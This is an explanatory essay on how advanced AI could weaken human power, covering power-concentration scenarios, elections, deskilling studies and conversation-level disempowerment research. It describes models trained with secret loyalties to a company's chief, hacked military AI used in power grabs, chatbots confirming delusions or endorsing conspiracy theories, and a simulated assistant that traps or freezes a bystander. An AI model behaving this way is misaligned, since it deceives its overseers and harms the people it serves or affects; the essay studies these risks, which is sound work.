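Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want, and they acknowledge past atrocities. They reply that even the worst systems depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. On this view, even bad rulers have had to meet a minimum standard, and AI threatens to remove that requirement. This reply seems fair, but it somewhat weakens the argument. If rulers who needed people often coerced them, then the good treatment that many people now enjoy must have other causes too, and some of those might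 remain after automation.

Pensioners, for example, no longer work, yet democracies pay them a great deal and let them vote. But people who still work and expect to retire one day fund most pensions, and there has never been a democracy in which everyone was retired.

### Extreme power concentration

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, is more concerned with who would control the AI. In *Extreme power concentration*, written for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice on major global problems, she starts from the number of people that big projects require. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Their leaders have to persuade all those people to cooperate. With a large enough AI workforce, a small group could do without them.

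The gains would also be unequal. People with more money can buy more computing power, and companies may keep their best models to themselves. If AI speeds up research on AI, the leading developer might extend its lead. Hadshar describes three ways such an advantage could lead to political control, and worries most about combinations of them.

One possibility is a power grab. An official might have military AI systems trained to obey that official instead of the law. A company might give its models *secret loyalties*, so that they appear to work normally while serving its chief executive. Or an attacker might hack the systems. Delegation makes these seizures of power possible, because the government must first have entrusted its weapons or administration to systems it cannot fully inspect.

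Economic forces, such as the intelligence curse and what Hadshar calls "outgrowing the world", could have the same result more slowly. No company now earns as much as 1% of the world's income. If one reached 1% and then doubled its income every year while everyone else's grew by 3%, it would have more than half of the world's income after about seven years and 99% after 14. If its income grew by 30% a year instead, it would take about 20 and 40 years to reach those shares. Rivals and governments would have plenty of time to react in the slower case, but rather little in the faster one.

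*Epistemic interference* is the erosion of most people's ability to understand what is happening and coordinate in their own interests. Powerful people may cause it deliberately, through secrecy or campaigns to win over individual politicians. It may also happen without any plan, if events move too fast for people to follow. Hadshar considers it the least studied of the three.

Hadshar illustrates the combination with an invented company, Apex AI. In 2029 it develops AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of falling behind China, puts all American AI development under a secret council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's computer systems. By 2032 AI companies pay most federal tax. The president wants to block a merger between Apex and its main rival, but the council's AI-generated forecasts predict economic collapse, and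 the attempt to block it fails. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers hear persuasive arguments for the merger. By 2035 the two companies' executives could seize control openly but no longer need to.

The other six council members could outvote Apex throughout, but they do not, because everything they know comes from systems that Apex built, much as the cooperative's board knew only what its manager reported. But the story also depends on the government's political choice to merge competing projects into one. Hadshar acknowledges that powerful people who stand to lose from the arrangement would have reason to oppose it.

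### Elections that turn on handouts

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a quieter future for a country like the United States. It still holds elections, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates. These groups rely increasingly on biased AI systems run by big technology companies, so they choose people who approve of what those companies do. Nobody has a job, and everyone depends on what the state provides. The candidate who offers the nicest handouts wins, and people go along with this because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment, and shape what people believe.

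Voters in this scenario still control the size of the handout, and they may watch it closely, as Alaskans watch their oil dividend. They have lost their say over the other decisions, partly because they don't pay attention to them and partly because no candidate offers an alternative.

Voters could insist that governments tax AI companies and share out the money while they still have the power to do so. Hadshar expects governments to do some of this, but doubts that it would be enough. Rich countries now give very little to poor ones, so people in poor countries might get nothing, and people who live on handouts cannot go on strike. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that a government that pays everyone's income and does not need their taxes gains power over them and has one less reason to listen to them. Drago and Laine add that a country with high taxes on AI might fall behind one with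 low taxes.

These are strong objections to payments that a government can cancel, but they apply less to property that people own outright. A later section discusses such property along with other remedies.

Whether voters can act in time depends on how fast the change comes. Suppose AI companies supply 5% of the US government's revenue. If that share doubles every four years, it will take 16 years to reach 80%, and Americans will vote in about four presidential elections in that time. If it doubles every year, it will take four years, and they may vote in only one. Norway's experience is only partly reassuring, because oil provides only about 30% of its government's revenue. Hadshar puts the figure at around 70% for the Gulf states and expects AI eventually to provide nearly all government revenue.

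### Cheap advice and who supplies it

AI might instead make voters harder to fool. In *AI and democracy*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) argues that citizens could use AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' past statements, which now takes time and expertise. Since 2016, Brazilian activists have used a program called Rosie to look for suspicious expense claims by members of parliament. Page also cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which using AI to investigate political questions made them better at telling true information from false.

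The participants gained about as much as people do from an ordinary internet search. This is an encouraging sign of AI's accuracy, but voters have had search engines for decades and many remain poorly informed. AI will make a large difference only if people who would not have searched are willing to ask a chatbot.

Some people would probably inform themselves if AI made it easier. In the roofing example, reading the bids was worth £12.50 to a member when nobody else had read them. A member who values a free evening at £30 would not spend one reading bids, but might spend five minutes on an AI summary. In the case where a block of 100 votes had cut the value of an informed vote to 10 pence, even five minutes would be too long. Making information easier to get helps people who stay ignorant because learning is too much work, but it does little for those who know what is wrong and expect to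 lose.

Page's hopeful scenario also requires AI companies to have little influence over the content of the advice. Hadshar warns that advisers might subtly favour the companies that built them. Someone might train them to do so, or the bias might develop because nobody checked for it. This is a possibility rather than a finding about today's advisers.

Even a small bias could matter a lot if everybody uses the same adviser. Suppose each of 1,001 members independently has a 55% chance of choosing the better roofer when the advice is honest. The majority will then almost always be right. If a slight tilt in the advice lowers that chance to 48%, the majority will be right only about 10% of the time. A member who checked one conversation would hardly notice the tilt. If half the members used a rival adviser tilted equally the other way, the biases would cancel out and the majority would almost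 always be right again. Competition between AI companies may therefore protect voters even if no company is impartial, as long as the companies do not all want the same thing.

### Who would be in control

The three accounts overlap, and Hadshar writes in *New 80k problem profile* that the other two each analyse only some of the possible scenarios. The table shows the main differences.

| | Intelligence curse | Gradual disempowerment | Extreme power concentration |
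|---|---|---|---|
| Who ends up in control | Governments and companies that earn from AI | Possibly no person at all, with AI systems making most decisions | A few people or organisations |
| Is one central actor necessary? | No, several could follow the same incentives | No, competition is enough | Yes, or a very small group |
| What happens to the public | The centre bypasses people because it does not need them | Institutions bypass people, who find them ever harder to understand | The centre misleads or bypasses people, and handouts may keep them content |

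In gradual disempowerment, splitting up the largest company would not solve the problem and might make it worse, because more competition would increase the pressure to replace people. In Hadshar's account, splitting it up would remove much of the danger. Anyone who wants to prevent disempowerment therefore has to decide which of the two scenarios is more likely.

### The position in late 2026

The resources for building AI are already concentrated. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that companies owned about 80% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they had identified, up from 40% in 2019. About three-quarters of the total was in the United States. Few organisations can afford to compete with Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, which together spent well over $200 billion on buildings and equipment in 2024, much of it for AI. But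 these companies are rivals, so the resources are concentrated in a small group and not yet in one actor.

Some companies also have models that the public cannot use. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* summarises a November 2026 report by the news site Axios, which spoke to more than two dozen people with knowledge of the matter. They described impressive gains in reasoning by internal models, problems that some of the models' abilities had caused in testing, and a dispute over whether development should continue. This supports Hadshar's premise that insiders will have better AI than everyone else. Companies may widen this gap for good reasons, such as withholding a dangerous model to protect the public.

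AI companies have shown some restraint despite their fear of falling behind. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. One pause does not show that companies would keep giving up an advantage for years.

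AI now does a large share of some kinds of work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, Anthropic stated in its stock market listing filing that its AI model Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. But programming at an AI company is about the most favourable case for automation, and whoever writes the code does not necessarily decide what to build.

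AI companies disagree about how likely AI is to cause mass job losses. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, who warned in May of "a real possibility" that AI will displace labour "at very large scale". The same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a jobs apocalypse unlikely.

Government revenue is furthest from what the argument predicts. Drago and Laine suggest watching how much of it comes from companies instead of people. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of revenue in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies. In the 2024 fiscal year, the US federal government got more than four-fifths of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes, and about a ninth from corporate income tax. Some of the individual income tax came from investors' profits rather than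 wages, so these figures somewhat overstate how much the government relies on workers, though it still could not do without them.

### The dispute of November 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI executive Dean Ball told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the driving force behind society. He said people in the industry do not necessarily think this is good, but "share the intuition that it is inevitable" (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes meeting an employee of a large AI lab who shared this view and expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but he saw no other option after the arrival of *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people.

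Mills (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Rival executives had been publicly criticising this idea without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman had said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He also calls giving control to AI a "terrible idea" in EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

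Mills contrasted these statements with earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces at length. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea". He argued that advocates of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, but that no gain in efficiency or safety would justify giving up legitimate government and the right to self-rule.

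Amodei called his view of automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, "mixed". He thought it could save many lives, but that some uses might need limits, including AI that builds the next generation of AI with too little supervision. He accused some rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, sided with Amodei against the slogans.

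On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) adds that OpenAI wants developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each new level of capability. OpenAI also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

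These companies compete for customers and public approval, so their statements are weak evidence of what they will do. Still, each leader publicly rejects giving AI formal authority to govern. Castro (2026) points out in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that whether machines should govern people is a separate question from how much of people's work and decision-making machines should take over.

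The two are hard to separate in practice, because real authority can move one task at a time. A minister who chooses among three policies drafted by an AI system still has formal authority, but if nobody in the ministry could have drafted a fourth or spotted a flaw in the three, the AI system has much of the real authority. Amodei's distinction would rule out an AI president, but it does not determine how many such tasks a government can automate before its own decisions become a formality.

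The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that most AI companies know people do not want a handover to AI but have no better plan. He quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as "roon", to explain why a handover is easier to oppose in principle than to prevent. Roon thinks organisations succeed by committing themselves to AI and end up handing more and more over to it.

Believing the outcome is inevitable could help bring it about. If each company expects the others to go ahead whatever it does, stopping alone looks pointless. The cooperative's members were in the same position when each stayed at home because they expected the others to do the same. Ball's lecture and OpenAI's call for shared standards might weaken that expectation, but only if companies believe their rivals will keep to the standards.

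### Partial and full automation

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios of AI risk, points out that these scenarios assume AI will progress without interruption. Much of the argument that most people will become unnecessary does depend on AI replacing nearly all human work, and a world in which it replaced only half would be very different.

Under full automation, strikes and tax boycotts would achieve nothing, and no soldier could refuse an order. People would still have their votes and their property, but these would protect them only if whoever controlled the machines obeyed the law. Hadshar accepts that those in control might be kind and that everyone might be rich, but people would have no way to insist on either.

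Partial automation reduces people's bargaining power without removing it. Suppose a government collects $900 billion, of which $800 billion depends on people's work. A strike by a quarter of all workers would cost it $200 billion, or 22% of its revenue. If AI takes over half the work and taxes on AI companies make up the difference, a strike by a quarter of the remaining workers would cost it $100 billion, or 11%.

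Some workers might gain influence. If keeping the electricity on takes ten steps and AI does nine of them, the engineers who do the tenth can still shut it off. But they may not use that influence on behalf of people who have lost their jobs. Rising pay would not prove that workers were safe. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection in which wages first rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them.

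Forecasts of severe job losses often describe only partial automation. According to Mint, Amodei predicted in May 2025 that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in the United States within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. Even at 20% unemployment, four-fifths of the labour force would be working and paying tax, so the government would still need them.

Losing entry-level jobs could do more harm to people's skills, because junior staff learn in those jobs how to judge experienced colleagues' work. Kulveit and colleagues describe *anticipatory disinvestment*, in which people and firms stop investing in skills that they expect AI to acquire. Suppose training as an auditor costs $100,000 and raises a person's pay by $15,000 a year, or $450,000 over a 30-year career. Someone who expects AI to take the job after six years would expect to get back only $90,000,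 and so to lose money by training. If enough people reason this way and AI never learns to do the job, there will be too few auditors.

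## What happens to people's effort and skill when AI decides

Even a fully trained auditor may check the figures less carefully if an AI system checks them too. Economists have modelled this problem, and researchers have begun to measure how working with AI affects the effort and skill of recruiters, doctors and programmers.

### Who gets the last word

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's theory of authority to a company that must give final authority over a decision to either an employee or an AI system. The AI takes the boss's place in the theory. With probability E, it learns what the options are worth and picks the best one for the company. Unlike a boss, it can learn this without effort.

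The rest works as in the original theory. The employee's favourite option is worth a fraction α of the company's own favourite to the company, and the company's favourite is worth a fraction β of the employee's own favourite to the employee. As with the subordinate, the employee's effort satisfies (1 − E)b = g′(e) if the AI has the last word and (1 − βE)b = g′(e) if the employee has it. The employee therefore works harder with the last word, but a better AI reduces the employee's effort in both cases. Even an employee with the last word can fall back on the AI's recommendation, and has less reason to search when that recommendation is better.

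Suppose each side's favourite is worth 1 to it, α is 0.8, β is 0.5, and an effort of x lowers the employee's payoff by 1.25x²/2. Without AI, the employee's effort is 0.80 and the company's payoff is 0.64. The next table gives the figures with AI.

| How often the AI knows the options | Effort if AI has the last word | Effort if employee has it | Company's payoff if AI has it | Company's payoff if employee has it |
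|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

An AI that knows the options 20% of the time leaves the company slightly worse off than no AI, even though it is free and never picks a bad option. The company loses more from the employee's reduced effort than it gains from the AI. If the AI knows the options between 30% and 67% of the time, the company should use it but let the employee make the final decision. Above 67%, the company does best if the AI makes the final decision.

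Athey and colleagues also find that the company should always give the AI the final decision if E is at least α. For example, an AI that succeeds only a third of the time should overrule an employee whose favourite option is worth less than a third as much to the company as the best one, however hard that employee works. In this model, the people whose aims differ most from the company's are the first to lose authority to AI.

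### When a less reliable AI is the better choice

Suppose the AI makes the final decision, and the employee either searches properly or makes no effort. A proper search succeeds 90% of the time and requires effort worth 0.15 to the employee. If the AI works 80% of the time, the employee's search will be useful 18% of the time, so it is worth the effort. The company gets 0.80 from the AI's choices and 0.14 from the employee's, or 0.94 in total.

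With an AI that works 90% of the time, the search would be useful only 9% of the time, so the employee stops searching and the company gets 0.90. The company is better off with the less reliable AI unless it can find one that works more than about 94% of the time.

This result depends on effort falling sharply as the AI improves. Athey and colleagues show that the company always prefers a more reliable AI if the employee's effort responds only weakly to the AI's reliability, or if the employee's choices are of little use to the company. In the table above, where effort falls steadily, the company does best with either the most reliable AI available or no AI.

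They classify AI systems by who should have the last word and whether the company wants the best AI it can get:

| | Company wants the best AI | Company wants a worse AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI has the last word | Replacement AI | Unreliable AI |
| Employee has the last word | Augmentation AI | Antagonistic AI |

An antagonistic AI makes recommendations that suit the employee so badly that the employee works harder to avoid relying on them. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) gives Athey's example of managers who prefer to hire people like themselves. An unbiased AI might prompt them to read every application so they could argue for their favourites. The company would get more effort, but biased managers would still make the decisions. Letting the AI overrule them would reduce the bias but lose that extra effort.

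In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an early test of the theory, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. Some worked without AI, and the others knew whether their AI was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. The job required mathematical ability, and the applications came from real people whose maths test scores Dell'Acqua could look up.

Recruiters did better with any of the AI systems than with none, and best with the perfect one. Those with the 75% AI spent more time on each application than those with the 85% AI and made somewhat better judgements. But the difference in accuracy was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that also took account of their confidence, not when Dell'Acqua counted right and wrong decisions. Experienced recruiters accounted for almost all of the benefit of the 75% AI, probably because they had more to add when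 they paid attention.

### Doctors after the AI is switched off

The recruiters could presumably have gone back to reading applications carefully as soon as they lost the AI, but someone who has lost a skill cannot recover so quickly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors get worse at working alone after using AI.

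In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who performed colonoscopies, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. The centres had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

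Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused all of the fall, the doctors missed adenomas in about one more patient in every 17. But the researchers did not randomise which doctors used AI or when, so a change in the patients or the season might explain part of the fall.

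Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before the doctors used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. They measured how often a doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
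|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors clearly improved while they had AI. They seem to have kept some of the gain afterwards, but that apparent lasting gain disappears once the analysis accounts for differences between doctors, some of whom did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. None of the changes among the experienced doctors was statistically significant.

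The Norwegian trial does not refute the Polish study. For experienced doctors, its margin of error runs from a fall of roughly five percentage points to a rise of about two. Its figures also would not show a decline limited to spotting polyps under 5 millimetres. The Norwegian doctors had agreed to take part, and knowing that someone would count the polyps they found may have kept them attentive.

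AI might even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors trained with and without AI detection. Those trained with it later did better on measures of quality, but the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

### Learning to program with AI

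A randomised trial gives stronger evidence that AI can stop people from learning something new. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of tools that lets a program do several things at once. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

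The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The difference is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for an experiment of this kind. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a programmer most needs to supervise AI. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this could have been due to chance.

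Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and identified six patterns in how the programmers used the assistant. In three, programmers asked for explanations, asked only about concepts, or questioned the AI about code it had written until they understood it. Average scores for these patterns ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, programmers left most of the writing or debugging to the AI, and average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. Those who delegated everything were the quickest, at 19.5 minutes.

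These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result because the programmers chose how to use the AI, and the better or more curious ones may have asked better questions. Only a few people followed each pattern. The trial also tested learning within about an hour, so it provides little evidence about whether experienced programmers forget what they already know. Still, the results suggest that how people use AI may matter as much as whether they use it.

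*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes similar results across the wider literature. In controlled experiments, people often do better while using AI but no better, or worse, once they work without it. The results depend on how the assistance is designed. The paper warns that these findings do not prove AI is eroding skills across society. Experiments that can measure learning involve few people, and companies' usage data on millions of people show what they produce but not what they have learned.

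Surveys can reach more people, but they rely on people's judgments of themselves. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 programmers at Microsoft about what AI let them do that they could not do before. About 37% described work that had previously been beyond them, and many said they had learned new skills. These answers suggest that AI can extend what people are able to do. But a programmer who finishes an unfamiliar task with AI may feel more skilled than a quiz would show, and working for a company that sells AI may have influenced the answers.

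### What 1.5 million conversations contain

People also ask AI what to believe, whom to blame and what to say to their partners. Sharma and colleagues studied such conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for signs that the conversations could disempower people, which they define as distorting people's beliefs about reality, their value judgements or their actions.

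The researchers could seldom see what people really valued or what they did after a conversation, so they mostly measured the *potential* for each distortion, rating it as none, mild, moderate or severe. The rates for severe cases come from Anthropic's summary of the research.

| Kind of distortion | What a severe case looks like | How often it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
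| Value judgement | The user relies on the AI for moral judgements in general | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

A small AI model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". The filter also removed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. The rates are therefore rough estimates.

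Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software. If Claude's rate applied to a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion.

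Sharma and colleagues found signs of resulting harm in a few conversations. Some users appeared to act on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed (0.048% of conversations), and others regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them (0.018%). The true figures are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never come back to tell the chatbot.

Anthropic keeps most conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most noticeably around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. Users talked more about sensitive subjects, but the share also rose within those subjects. Perhaps people trusted Claude with more personal problems over time. Or, as the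 models made fewer simple mistakes, users may have sent less feedback about those, so a larger proportion of the feedback was about personal matters.

Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to the average conversation. Their approval rate fell below average when they seemed to regret something they had done. It stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it, presumably because they still believed it. Anthropic notes that users usually asked for this kind of help, with questions such as "what should I do?", and rarely objected to the answers.

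This could affect how companies train AI, since they often use people's preferences to teach a model which answers are better. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's *preference models*, which predict the answers that people would prefer. They used it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts written to get Claude to take over someone's judgement. Choosing the preferred answer did not much change how often Claude did so. Training on preferences may therefore leave the problem roughly as it is, at least on artificial prompts like these.

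All of the data come from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic also employed two of the four authors, and its models rated the conversations. The company did publish unflattering results about its product, and the authors released their rating instructions so others could repeat the analysis on other chatbots. But outsiders cannot check the original conversations, and Claude's users may differ from other AI users.

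### How helping one person can weaken another

Some people may lose influence because of an AI they never use. For example, a manager's AI assistant might keep reserving the best meeting rooms until nobody else can arrange a meeting. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in a simple simulated world.

They measured *empowerment*, which here means a person's influence over their own future states. More exactly, it is the *mutual information* between the person's actions and what happens a few steps later:

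empowerment = uncertainty about the future − uncertainty that remains once the person's actions are known

Suppose someone at a crossroads is equally likely to take any of four roads, each leading to a different place. Learning which road they chose gives an observer two bits of information about where they will end up, so the person's empowerment is two bits.

If boxes block two of the roads, so anyone who tries them stays put, it falls to 1.5 bits. If boxes block all four, it is zero. It is also zero if a bus takes the person to a random place whichever road they choose. The person could still end up in any of the four places, but their choice doesn't affect which one.

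The original version of this measure used the highest value a person could achieve by varying their actions. Yang and colleagues used the value that results from how the person actually behaves. Their version is easier to calculate, but it can give a low score to someone who always takes the same road, even if they could have taken another.

Yang and colleagues simulated a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each tried to reach a target square, and got a new target whenever they succeeded. The researchers trained an AI assistant to help only the user, either by increasing the user's empowerment or by working out the user's goal and helping the user reach it. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

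The experiment used 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant could do | Assistant increases user's empowerment | Assistant pursues user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

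The assistant harmed the bystander without being programmed to. In one layout, it pushed boxes towards the bystander's target and then stood on it for the rest of the run. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. An assistant that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that an assistant pursuing the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as interference, whereas one increasing the user's empowerment already accounted for them.

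The paper counts any loss of empowerment, however small, so an assistant with no overall effect might still slightly reduce the bystander's empowerment in about half the layouts and increase it in the rest. This makes the 96% much more striking than the 43%. The paper also measures loss against a random assistant, whose moves would sometimes free a trapped bystander. An assistant that leaves the bystander in the corner can therefore count as disempowering, even though the bystander is no worse off than with no assistant.

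Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to increase the sum of both people's empowerment. They tested it in 106 layouts where the ordinary assistant had harmed the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and did not change significantly in the others, but the user reached fewer targets. Someone therefore has to decide how much the user should give up, and that gets harder when many bystanders want different things.

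### From individual tasks to political power

Most of these studies concern people whose employers want them to stay capable. A hospital does not benefit when its doctors miss adenomas, and a software company is worse off if its programmers cannot find faults, so both have a reason to look for lost skill and pay for practice. But the cooperative's manager may be better off if the members can no longer read the accounts. None of the trials with doctors, programmers or recruiters included a central actor who gained when other people made less effort or lost skill.

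Athey and colleagues' model suggests how such an actor might behave. When the employee has the last word and the AI is the one in the first table that is informed about the options 80% of the time, the employee's effort is 0.48 and the AI's recommendation determines 42% of decisions. If the AI's choices suited the employee better, so that β rose from 0.5 to 0.9, effort would fall to 0.22 and the AI's recommendation would determine 62% of decisions.

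A company that needs its employees' knowledge might therefore make its AI less agreeable. A ruler who doesn't want citizens checking government decisions could make it more agreeable, and the citizens might welcome it. Ratings of Claude's conversations fit this possibility, since users often approved of answers that made judgements for them. But those answers mostly concerned private life, and approving of relationship advice is very different from letting a government do as it likes.

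A group whose average skill falls need not lose political control either, because a few capable members may be enough to keep its leaders in check. A dozen members of the cooperative could perhaps use AI to study the accounts, much as some of Shen and Tamkin's programmers used it to understand Trio. Average skill would matter more if those dozen had to persuade the rest, who might no longer be able to tell a good argument from a bad one.

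*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) comes closer to studying a central actor. An organisation that buys an AI adviser delegates some of its judgement to a system whose limits the seller has set, which Park calls *stacked delegation*. Managers can change the AI's instructions but cannot undo the values the seller trained into it. They keep the formal authority to decide, while the seller gains some real authority over which options the AI will recommend.

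Park tested this with 20 business dilemmas, each with two options, and checked whether a legitimate reason, such as a crisis, would reverse the AI's recommendation. Meta's Llama model was much harder to sway after its training in values than before. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid or more so. The training also changed whose interests Llama put first when Park asked it to rank the groups a decision would affect.

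A strong initial preference is especially hard to reverse. On Park's measure, a model that favours an option 99% of the time has to move about three times as far from its usual behaviour to reverse that preference as one that favours it 90% of the time.

Some of this rigidity is desirable, because few people would want an AI that recommended hiding a dangerous fault whenever sales were poor. Managers can also ignore a recommendation or switch to another company's AI. Park's experiments tested AI models, not whether managers followed their recommendations. Switching would help less if a few companies supplied most of the advice and trained their models towards similar values. Managers would also need to notice that the AI kept leaving out an option they might have chosen.

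## When handing over decisions is not a loss of power

People can rely on a manager, a government or an AI adviser without losing any power, and nobody could get through a week without leaving most decisions to others.

Suppose the cooperative makes 40 decisions a year and each takes five hours to study. A member who studied them all would spend 200 hours. A thousand members would spend 200,000 hours, the equivalent of more than 100 full-time jobs, on work that the manager does in 200 hours. If members value their free time at £10 an hour, studying everything would cost each of them £2,000 a year, so they would be better off with a manager even if the manager wasted £500 of each member's money a year.

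A specialist will also usually make a better decision than the person who delegates it. A member who reads about lifts for five hours will still know less than an engineer who has repaired 500 of them. McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation?*, points out that people delegate whenever they visit a doctor or send a child to school, and that doctors pass some tasks to specialists.

Some people would also rather do something else. A member who spends the evening of the annual meeting with friends may know exactly what they are giving up. Forcing everyone to attend would take away a freedom that many members value more than a say in decisions about boilers.

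These are good reasons to let the manager do the work, but weaker reasons to stop checking it. Having two members check each decision would take 400 hours a year, or 24 minutes per member.

### Delegation and abdication

Kiewiet and McCubbins argue in *The Logic of Delegation* (1991) that whether a legislature keeps control depends on how well it delegates, not on how much. Many political scientists have held instead that a legislature that delegates eventually loses all control, a view called the *abdication hypothesis*.

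Wikisum's *Kiewiet and McCubbins*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, lists four ways to control a delegate: a careful contract, careful selection, monitoring, and giving someone else the power to block the delegate. The cooperative's members could cap what the manager may spend without a vote, hire someone with a history of disclosing accounts, order a yearly audit, and require a second signature on large contracts.

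In 1921, for example, Congress gave the president the job of proposing a federal budget each year, through a new Bureau of the Budget. The Republican majority wanted lower spending and expected the bureau to help, so it was pursuing its own goal rather than abdicating. The bureau later reviewed what departments planned to tell Congress, but Congress could still question department heads directly, and the bureau could not control their answers.

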